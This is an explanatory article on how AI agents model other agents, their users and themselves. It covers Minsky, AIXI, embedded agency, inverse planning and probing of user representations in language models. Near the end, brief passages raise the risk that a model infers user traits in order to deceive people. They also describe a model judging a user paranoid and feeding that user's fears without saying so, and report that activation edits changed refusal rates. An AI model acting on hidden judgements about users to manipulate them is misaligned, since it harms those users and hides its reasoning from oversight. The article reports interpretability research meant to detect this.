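# How an agent models other agents, its users and itself

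## Models, descriptions and agents that are part of their environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and acts on them, usually in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that can send email are all agents. Many agents plan with a world model, the part of the system that predicts what will happen, including what would happen if the agent acted in a given way. When other agents share the environment, a good prediction has to account for what they will do, so the world model comes to include descriptions of them. The agent also has to predict what the people who instruct it will do and, less obviously, what it will do itself, since its own actions change the environment too.

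Suppose Dana keeps her appointments in one calendar. A scheduling agent (the scheduler) has permission to add, move and delete meetings for her. A booking agent watches the same calendar and buys train tickets for any meeting out of town. Dana also edits the calendar by hand. If the scheduler moves a meeting in Leeds from Tuesday to Thursday, the booking agent will exchange the ticket, perhaps within the hour and perhaps overnight. Dana may move the meeting back because she keeps Thursdays free for writing, which she has never told the software. The scheduler cannot predict from the calendar alone what the calendar will look like on Friday. It also needs information about the booking agent and Dana, and about itself, because it will make more changes before Friday.

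### What makes one thing a model of another

In his 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*, Marvin Minsky defined an object A* as a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that B cares about. Minsky insisted on including the observer. He argued that leaving out the observer's purposes leads to a circular definition or a dispute about which features of A are essential.

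Under this definition, A* need not resemble A. Suppose the scheduler stores the facts that the booking agent usually exchanges tickets within the hour and never buys a seat on a train before seven. This is a good model for the scheduler because it gives the right answers to questions that come up in scheduling, but it would be useless to an engineer who wants to know why the booking agent crashed. Minsky also linked models to hypothetical questions. In his account, a creature shows some knowledge of the world if it can answer a question about an experiment without performing it. "What would happen if this meeting moved to Thursday?" is such a question.

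A description is any stored structure that an agent can use to answer questions about a particular system. It may be a program, a table or a set of learned parameters. A user model is a description of a person who instructs or uses the agent, covering their goals, knowledge and habits. A self-description is the description in an agent's world model that refers to the agent itself.

Minsky went on to the case where the thing that does the modelling is also part of what it models. Let M be a person or a machine and W the world, M included. An onlooker who sees M answer questions about the world will credit M with some inner mechanism for doing so, W\*. Since M is part of the world, W\* can contain a model of M, which Minsky wrote M\*. One of the facts about M is that it has a world model, so M\* can contain a model of that, W\*\*. And W\*\* may contain a model of M\*, which is M\*\*. With the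 scheduler in the place of M, the four terms come out like this:

| Term | What it is a model of | A question the scheduler could answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| W\* | the world | When does the Leeds meeting start? |
| M\* | the scheduler | How many changes can the scheduler make in a minute? |
| W\*\* | the scheduler's world model, W\* | What sorts of event does the scheduler's world model leave out? |
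| M\*\* | the scheduler's model of itself, M\* | What kind of thing is the scheduler? |

In Minsky's examples, a man consults M\* about his height and M\*\* about the broad question of what kind of thing he is. Minsky used M\*\* to explain why people believe they have a mind as well as a body. He suggested that a person's M\* falls roughly into two parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for social and psychological life. Someone who is asked about their own nature consults M\*\*, finds the two parts there, and reports having both a mind and a body. Minsky concluded that the strength of this conviction is evidence only about the person's model of themselves, and he expected intelligent machines to be just as stubborn about it.

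Minsky acknowledged that it is hard to say what "contains" means here, because W\*\* must be able to run W\* as a subroutine, which makes W\* part of W\*\*, yet W\*\* is also part of W\*. He also doubted that an intelligent machine's knowledge could be found in a separate place from its general machinery. He saw no logical difficulty in the apparently endless stack of models, since an inner model can be much simpler than the thing it models. The table is best read as a way of sorting questions, and it does not imply that the scheduler's memory has four separate compartments.

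### World models, policies and probabilities

Since 1965 the phrase "world model" has spread through several fields and taken on a different meaning in each. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that surveys more than 400 works, that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Under their core definition, a world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. The agent chooses the action separately, based on its goal and current observations.

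A world model that only looks one step ahead is of limited use to the scheduler. To compare two plans, the scheduler has to predict a sequence of events: the meeting moves, the booking agent exchanges the ticket, Dana objects or does not, and the scheduler responds to what she did. Chu and colleagues call a model that can do this a simulator, and they distinguish the kinds of regularity that a simulation must respect. The calendar software follows the rules of a digital world, while Dana, with her goals and unspoken habits, belongs to what they call the social world. Because the last step is the scheduler's own response, the scheduler must also predict its own behavior.

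An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the usual formal version in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A history h is the record of an agent's actions and percepts so far, where a percept is an observation together with a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible next action a, given the history. An environment ν assigns a probability ν(e | h, a) to each possible next percept e, given the history and the action. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every possible history. For the scheduler, the booking agent and Dana are part of ν, though each of them also has a policy.

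The scheduler does not know which environment it is in, so before it sees any evidence it gives each hypothesis a probability, called the prior. After each percept, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the percept, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior. Suppose the scheduler considers two hypotheses, that the booking agent is fast and exchanges a ticket within the hour 90% of the time, or that it is slow and does so 10% of the time. The scheduler's prior is 20% for fast and 80% for slow. It moves a meeting, and a new ticket arrives in twenty minutes. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for fast and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for slow, so the posterior for fast is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. A second exchange within the hour raises it to about 95%.

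Because updating multiplies the prior, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. If the booking agent works fast on weekdays and slowly at weekends, but the scheduler's hypotheses don't include that pattern, no amount of observation will add it. Meulemans and colleagues restate the classic theorem that if the prior gives the true environment positive probability, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities as the history grows. Game theorists call this condition on the prior a grain of truth. The theorem holds even if the environment keeps changing, for instance because other agents in it are learning.

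### Outside the environment or inside it

The last few paragraphs treated the policy and the environment as separate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show how much that separation assumes. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing in it can alter how he thinks. An agent in this position is called dualistic.

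Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent, is part of the environment she is trying to change. That environment is not a function she can feed inputs into, and her decisions are themselves facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of such an agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment and so cannot store a detailed model of the whole, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts much like those of everything else. They warn against treating these properties as independent. For example, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and then it is no longer clear which outputs belong to which of them.

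An engineer could build the scheduler on Alexei's plan, with the state of the calendar as input and edits as output, and this would work for most purposes. But suppose the scheduler runs on the office server, and one calendar entry is a maintenance window during which that server restarts. If the scheduler moves that entry, it changes when, and perhaps in what version, it will itself be running. Or suppose a colleague of Dana's has a scheduler of the same make, with access to some of the same meetings. An edit in the log might then have come from either program. These situations are not unusual, and the dualistic picture has no natural way to describe them.

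### AIXI

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is a fully worked-out example of the dualistic picture. It is meant to act as well as any agent could with unlimited computing time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) represents the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. One machine, p, is the agent's policy, and the other, q, is the environment. Two tapes connect them, corresponding to Alexei's controller and screen. The agent writes its actions on the first, where the environment reads them, and the environment writes percepts on the second, where the agent reads them. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can neither read nor write.

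AIXI does not know which q it faces, so it considers every program that could be the environment. In words, its rule is as follows. Keep all the programs that would have produced the percepts received so far, given the actions taken so far. Give each a weight that shrinks as the program gets longer. Work out the total future reward that each predicts for the possible courses of action, average these totals by weight, and take the action that opens the best course. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits this into one line:

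$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life; a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards; U is a universal machine, which can run any program; and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The sum on the far right is over the programs that turn the actions a₁…aₘ into exactly the percepts o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so one extra bit halves its weight. The term in square brackets is the reward still to come. The maximums and sums alternate because the agent chooses, sees what happens, then chooses again, as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.

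In a toy version of AIXI, a scheduling agent has one cycle left and two remaining programs. Program A is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 if the agent moves a meeting. Program B is 12 bits long and predicts 0. Both predict 0.3 if the meeting stays where it is. Because A is two bits shorter, it has four times B's weight. Moving the meeting is therefore worth 0.8 on average and leaving it is worth 0.3, so the agent moves it. If the reward were 0 and the agent had another cycle, A would be eliminated for contradicting the history. Only B would remain, and the agent would leave the next meeting where it is. AIXI also learns by eliminating programs, but it starts with every possible program.

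The expression U(q, a₁…aₘ) matters for self-description because the actions in it are inputs. Each hypothesis is a conditional claim that if these actions go in, these percepts come out, and it covers actions that AIXI will never take as well as those it will. No hypothesis gives any probability to the actions themselves. A program q could simulate Dana, the booking agent, or even software much like AIXI, but the string a₁…aₘ would still come from outside q, and nothing in q would describe the system that produced it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the environment in AIXI's hypotheses to something built with a slot for the agent to fit into.

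The maximums in the formula assume that at every future cycle the agent will pick whatever looks best by the same rule. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, meaning that its actions respond to what it perceives but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. An AIXI-like scheduler could learn that the calendar goes blank for ten minutes after a server restart. But if the restart brought back an older version of the scheduler with different habits, the formula could not represent that change.

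Computability is a second barrier. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program, but no program can carry out AIXI's rule exactly. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that an environment containing another AIXI falls outside these hypotheses, so the convergence theorem no longer applies to AIXI's predictions there.

Hutter's description of AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment" can mislead newcomers, because he means only that AIXI interacts with its environment. In the 2012 article, he suggested that self-awareness might technically require only that an agent have and use a model of itself, including its own algorithm. He asked whether AIXI meets this requirement but left the question open. Based on the formula above, it seems that AIXI does not.

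It is easy to give AIXI a self-model, but that alone does not make it an embedded agent like Emmy rather than a dualistic one like Alexei. A variant called Self-AIXI predicts its own actions using a second set of hypotheses about which policy it is running. Meulemans and colleagues still call it "decoupled", their word for dualistic, because it keeps these hypotheses separate from its hypotheses about the environment. They propose using hypotheses about whole universes instead. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts, so evidence about one can bear on the other. Suppose the scheduler and the booking agent come from the same developer, and the scheduler notices that it puts off its own changes until night. That is some reason to expect the booking agent to do the same, but an agent with two separate sets of hypotheses cannot draw this inference.

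Even this step brings difficulties. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct version, in which AIXI's universal predictor treats actions and percepts as one long sequence. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this predictor fails to learn an environment in which every percept simply copies the action before it. The pattern is simple, but this is a worst-case result. No computer program could generate those action sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent might never produce them, so it remains unknown how it would do in reasonable environments. A standard adjustment to the predictor also restores learning wherever the environment is deterministic. The universe-based agents are still somewhere between Alexei and Emmy, since they have well-defined channels for actions and percepts and, in their universal form, consider every computable universe, which no agent smaller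 than its world could do.

Because the scheduler is part of the world it models, it has to do four things. It has to describe the booking agent and Dana from what they do and say. It has to identify itself in its world model by working out which system's edits it controls. It also has to learn how it behaves, since an agent can know which program it is and still be wrong about what that program does. Finally, it has to choose what to do using a world model that already contains a prediction of its choice.

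## How an agent describes other agents and its users

The calendar software deletes old reminders from Dana's calendar, and the scheduler can predict this with one rule about dates. Knowing Dana's goals can help the scheduler predict what she will do, even in a week unlike any it has seen. Chu and colleagues list beliefs, goals and norms among the things a model of the social world has to get right. Beliefs and goals are useful for describing only some systems, though, so the scheduler needs a way to tell which ones.

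### When something deserves a description as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated this as a choice between ways of explaining a system. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what the system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this choice into a calculation. A device description gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its inputs, while an agent description gives the goal that the system pursues. Any system can have both descriptions, and the observer calculates which one better accounts for what it did.

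Three of Dennett's examples show when it helps to describe a system as an agent. Newton's laws predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while a wish to reach the ground would explain why it falls but not why it follows that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The third example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the board, without looking ahead. Its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behavior. So describing a system as an agent can be justified even when its machinery is purely reactive.

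In the calculation, the observer records a sequence of inputs x and outputs y. Each device description on its list gives some probability to those outputs, and a weighted average over the list gives M_d(y | x). For agents, the observer lists possible goals and works out which actions would serve each goal best. It assumes that the agent takes one of the best actions most of the time and some other action with a small probability ε. Averaging over goals and values of ε gives M_g(y | x). If both kinds of description start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives:

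$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead. Each agent description gives the triangle one balloon as its goal. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means the description fits the moves better.

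| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

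The logarithms make the differences look smaller than they are. A gap of 6.85 for the straight run to the magenta balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also attributes the slow trip to the blue balloon to an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there at all. Neither description accounts well for the random moves, but the method still gives a 92% probability of a device because it can only compare the descriptions it has.

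The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. The list of four did not include avoiding walls, which someone might call the wall-follower's goal, and an observer who included it could find less difference between the agent and device descriptions. A deeper problem arises if the observer counts every possible program as a device. Some of those programs take a goal and plan for it, so anything with a short agent description also has a device description only a fixed amount longer. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which reduces the problem. They have shown that the comparison gives sensible answers in a toy world but leave open how well it matches human judgement.

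*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a different test, which Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the rail company begins to cancel the hotel room whenever a customer exchanges a ticket. The booking agent passes the test if it would change its habits once it knew this. The result does not depend on which goals the observer lists. But ordinary behaviour rarely shows what a system would do if its actions had different effects, so the observer needs an experiment or some knowledge of how the system works. The scheduler mostly has a log of past edits, so the Bayesian comparison is easier for it to use.

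### Choosing among known types

Researchers have many ways of modelling other agents, which Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey. One of the simplest is to write down a few candidate policies, called types, and work out which of them fits. The agent gives each type a prior probability and updates it whenever the other agent acts, just as the scheduler did with its fast and slow hypotheses about the booking agent. In symbols, for a type θ and the actions a₁…aₙ seen so far:

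$$P(\theta\mid a_1\ldots a_n)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(a_t\mid h_t,\theta)$$

Here hₜ is the history before action aₜ. To predict the next action, the agent averages the types' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. It can then choose its own action based on this prediction.

Suppose the scheduler models Dana as one of two equally likely types. A morning-lover picks a morning slot with probability 0.8, and an afternoon-lover does so with probability 0.3. Dana picks a morning, another morning and then an afternoon. The probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a morning-lover and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for an afternoon-lover. The posterior probability that Dana is a morning-lover is therefore 0.128 / 0.191, or about 0.67. The probability that Dana's next choice is a morning is about 0.64, which is between the two types' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3.

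The scheduler could learn something from three choices because its list of types was so short. But a short list is risky if the true type is missing from it. Suppose Dana picks mornings 55% of the time, with no further pattern. After 200 choices, 110 of them mornings, the scheduler would be more than 99% sure that she is an afternoon-lover, and more data would make it more certain. It would give each morning a probability of about 0.3, which is a worse forecast than a coin flip. The scheduler makes this mistake because a morning-lover would rarely pick afternoons, so each of the 90 afternoons is strong evidence against that type.

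The posterior doesn't reveal this problem, because it only compares the types with one another. The scheduler can detect it by comparing Dana's choices with what a type predicts. If Dana were an afternoon-lover, she would choose about 60 mornings in 200, give or take 6 or 7, so 110 should make the scheduler suspect its list of types. The scheduler could also add a type with no fixed rate, which estimates the rate from the choices so far. That type would become more probable than both of the others long before the two-hundredth choice. Orseau and colleagues build their device descriptions in much this way, from counts of what the triangle did in each situation. A type like this learns more slowly than a correct type would, and it still misses anything the counts leave out, such as the day of the week.

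### Inferring goals from actions

A list of types becomes unwieldy when the other agent faces many different situations, because each type is a policy that has to cover all of them. Inverse planning uses a list of goals instead. The observer works out how the other agent would plan for each goal, then picks the goal that makes the observed actions most likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled people as rational planners and inferred their intentions from their actions in this way.

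Planning for a goal g gives a value Q to each action a in each situation s, which measures how well things can be expected to go after that action. People do not always take the best action, so the observer also needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. A common one is the softmax rule:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

The number β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. Under this rule, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas the ε in the gridworld makes all wrong moves equally likely. The rest of the calculation is the same as for types, with goals in place of types.

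Suppose the scheduler has put the Leeds meeting on a Thursday, and Dana can leave it there or move it to Tuesday or Friday. If she wants Thursdays free for writing, Thursday, Tuesday and Friday are worth 0, 2 and 2 to her. If she wants cheap tickets, and fares are lowest on Tuesday, they are worth 0, 2 and 0. Dana moves the meeting to Friday. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is 0.47 under the writing goal and 0.11 under the cheap-ticket goal, so if both goals were equally likely beforehand, the writing goal now has a probability of 81%. With β = 2, it has a probability of 97%, because the scheduler assumes that Dana is more likely to choose the options she values most, which makes her edit stronger evidence of what she wants.

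The scheduler can now predict what Dana will do in cases it has never seen. If she protects Thursdays for writing, she will probably also decline a Thursday lunch, although no lunch has ever appeared in the log. A table of her past habits would not support that prediction.

People also change their minds, as Baker and colleagues noted. Orseau and colleagues handle this by letting the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). In one of their runs, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, then turns round and heads for another. If the observer assumes a single fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5, so the observer would mistake the change of mind for mechanical behaviour. If the observer allows the goal to change, the agent description scores 30.3.

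Habitual mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose Dana has a standing gym class on Mondays and skips it every week, regretting it each time. The softmax rule treats each absence as an independent slip. If a slip has a probability of 0.2, the probability of ten in a row is about one in ten million, so the scheduler will soon infer that Dana doesn't want to exercise. Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that inference can go wrong in this way because human errors are often systematic.

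### Using one's own decision procedure

The scheduler could use its own planner for inverse planning, by imagining itself in the other agent's position with a candidate goal and seeing what it would do. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent's policy is a neural network that takes in the situation, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other agent's goal. When the other agent moves, the first agent runs the same network with the roles swapped, putting the guess in the place of its own goal. It then adjusts the guess, but not the network, to make the other agent's actual move more likely, and uses the new guess when it picks its next action.

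This saves the agent from learning a second model, and its predictions of others can improve as its own policy does. Their accuracy depends on how alike the agents are. Dana's colleague has a scheduler of the same make, so the method could predict that scheduler almost exactly if the guess at its goal is right. The method is less suited to predicting Dana, who can't compare thousands of arrangements as her scheduler can and may forget appointments. If she leaves two meetings overlapping because she didn't notice, the scheduler will look for a goal that makes the overlap a good idea.

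An agent can also learn a separate model of other agents from data. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes discriminative methods from generative ones. Roughly, a discriminative method learns to predict the property of interest, such as the next move, directly from observed behaviour, while a generative method learns the structure that produces the behaviour. According to the survey, models that include the other agent's model of oneself usually limit this nesting to a fixed depth. With a learned model, an agent doesn't have to assume that others decide as it does, but it needs enough examples of their behaviour, and a scheduler has hardly any for a new user.

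### What is different about users

If the scheduler misjudges the booking agent, it makes a bad forecast. Misjudging Dana can also lead it to work effectively toward the wrong goal, because it is meant to serve hers. Dana tells it some of her goals but leaves out whatever seems obvious to her. When she writes "clear my Thursday", for example, she doesn't say that the scheduler should move her dentist's appointment rather than delete it. The scheduler has to treat her instruction as evidence about her goals as well as a command, and infer what she left out.

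One of the earliest programs to model its users was Grundy, which Elaine Rich described in 1979. Grundy recommended novels. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few words, and some of those words triggered stereotypes, which were sets of traits that tend to occur together. Each stereotype filled in traits the user had not mentioned, with a confidence rating for each, and a general stereotype for any person supplied the rest. When someone turned down a book, Grundy asked what they disliked about it and revised its description of them.

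Like a type, a stereotype lets the program make guesses before it has any history. Grundy could also combine several stereotypes and correct a single trait without discarding the others, which the simple list of types for Dana does not allow. If a new user mentioned having small children, a scheduler built along these lines might keep their late afternoons free. It would need to drop that guess quickly if the user's partner did the school run.

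Developers of modern language models face the same choice between modelling a general person and a particular one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score well with it. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* that the usual method has a single reward model for everybody and so assumes that everyone wants the same thing. In effect, it keeps only Grundy's stereotype for any person. Their method learns to summarize each user, so that training can account for individual differences.

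### Why behaviour does not settle what a user wants

Even if the scheduler had watched Dana for years and could predict her every edit, it might still not know what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why by splitting a person into two parts. The reward function R scores every action in every situation. The planner p, which contains all of the person's good sense and biases, turns a reward function into a policy. An observer can see only the policy, π = p(R).

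For any reward function at all, there is some planner that would produce Dana's behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and outputs π whatever it is given. Watching Dana therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the scheduler assumes something about how she plans. Each of these pairs fits everything she does:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
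|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with some human biases | Free Thursdays are good | Dana wants time to write |
| Ignores the reward function | Zero for everything | Dana wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes whatever scores highest at that moment | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Dana wants all that she does, mistakes included |
| The sensible planner applied to the reverse of the reward | Free Thursdays are bad | Dana hates free Thursdays and always works against herself |

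The scheduler can predict her calendar equally well with any of the pairs, but its choice matters when it acts for her. Under the second pair it could do as it liked, under the third it should preserve her double bookings, and under the last it should fill her Thursdays with meetings. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an existing result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the scheduler follows, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

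Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor would not pick out the sensible reading, even though that reading looks simpler. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits Dana, a short extra piece of code can run its planner on its reward function to get π, and a little more code can build a planner that always returns π. The program for the pair in which she wants nothing is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what Dana wants from its exact opposite.

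They then argue that the sensible pair is probably much longer than these degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This half of the argument is less secure than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, and it rests partly on nobody having yet found a simple way to separate preferences from biases.

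A technical objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the small pieces of code described above are short. The objection doesn't help the scheduler much, because whoever designed the special language would already need to know the sensible pair.

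A more ambitious reply is that many biases may be the best use of a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved, and so are not errors. If so, an observer could work out a plausible planner from the limits on human thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this looks extremely difficult in practice. They add that it would assume people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they regard as plainly false.

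People guess one another's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions", which they did not get from observation alone. They hope that a small set of these assumptions would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. One attempt they cite starts from the softmax model of a noisy but rational person and adjusts the planner to fit someone who errs systematically.

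So the theorem still allows plenty of useful inference about users, as long as the designer supplies some assumptions. Asking Dana is an obvious next step and will usually help. But her answer is also behaviour, and the scheduler can learn from it only by assuming that she means what she says and knows reasonably well what she wants. That assumption seems safe for a question about Thursdays, but less safe for a question about whether she would rather go to the gym.

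### User models inside language models

A language model could learn something like stereotypes from text. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* warns that models can infer facts about the author of a text, which threatens privacy and could make it easier for a future system to deceive people. Researchers check whether a model has formed a description of its user by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers computes to predict the next word. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers.

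In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to look for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. Their "reading probes" used activations taken after a prompt about the user, while their "control probes", which they used to steer the model, used activations from the end of the user's message. They also built a dashboard where users could see and change the model's apparent picture of them.

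The probes were highly accurate, but the wording of the conversations could explain this. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. It used no language model, so its accuracy shows how much can be predicted from wording alone.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Always guessing the commonest answer |
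|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

The reading probes' accuracies are all within the margin of error of the word-count classifier's, and the control probes' are all lower. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2-Chat ones, its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90% for the three attributes with data from both, so part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's style of role-play. On some tests of whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, published probes score 96% or more, while a classifier that uses only the wording does no better than chance. For user attributes, Garg concludes that the published accuracies establish neither that the model has a user model nor that it lacks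 one. The role-players wrote the conversations to display each attribute, which made the attributes easy for a classifier to detect. The analysis is recent work by a single independent researcher, though anyone with the released conversations can repeat it.

A probe shows that a researcher can use a language model's activations to answer questions about the user. Under Minsky's definition, the language model has a user model of its own only if it also uses those activations this way. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the language model's behaviour changes.

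*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed around such changes. The researchers worked with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo-3. They used about 58,000 texts, nearly half of them real conversations and the rest adversarial prompts. For each text, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from continent to trust in AI, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They wanted to capture the model's answers whether or not those were right about the real person.

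Holmov and colleagues then ran two copies of the model without changing its parameters. One copy was given the conversation, and a small trained component compressed its activations into 128 numbers. The other was given only a question about the user, and a second trained component added the 128 numbers to its activations. They trained both components until the second copy's answers roughly matched those the model gives when it has the whole conversation. Any information the second copy had about this particular user must therefore have come through the 128 numbers.

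Reading the user model this way works moderately well. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to every possible answer, probes on the 128 numbers reach 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations, and probes on the full activations reach 0.70 to 0.72. Changing the user model this way works better than older methods. In Llama-3.1, changing the 128 numbers, for example from "male" to "female", switched the model's answers 78% of the time. A change of the same size to the raw activations did so 21% of the time, and a random change 13%. Changing the 128 numbers also switched, on average, 37% of the answers about other attributes. In Qwen3, changing the 128 numbers beat changing the raw activations by only 13 percentage points.

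The rewriting results are harder than probe accuracy to explain by wording, because the text stays the same while the model's internal numbers change. Besides changing answers to multiple-choice questions, the edits could change the main character of a story or the film the model recommended. Editing the user's apparent intentions also changed how often Llama-3.1 refused a fixed set of harmful requests. The questions may still have helped to create what they measured. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of attributes and questions shaped the result, which may leave out much of what the models represent about a user.

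They also found that probes trained on prompts that state or strongly hint at an attribute scored 0.98 or more on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A model may represent "the user said she is a student" quite differently from a student's way of writing. Together with Garg's results, this suggests that a probe's high accuracy on role-played users is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on real ones.

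When Holmov and colleagues averaged the 128 numbers over many users, they got a sort of default person. In all three models the default is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, although the models assign high confidence only to the last of these. Rich built a stereotype for any person into Grundy, whereas this default probably reflects the conversations that Holmov and colleagues used.

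Researchers who use fixed questions can only find what they thought to ask about. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders of this kind to describe users. They report that the decoder did better than asking the model directly, and that it predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internals. They worry, among other things, that a model might judge a user to be paranoid and then feed the user's unfounded fears. The model could do this without mentioning the judgement in its answers, so a tool that reads it from the activations would be useful.

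A user model should also change when the user does. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested this on Llama 3.2-3B by switching to a user of a different age mid-conversation. The model's representation of age changed immediately if the new user announced the switch, and within one or two turns if not. The model was still poor at acknowledging the change or acting on it. This was one informal experiment on a small model, but it fits Choi and colleagues' finding that asking a model directly is a weak way to learn what it has inferred.

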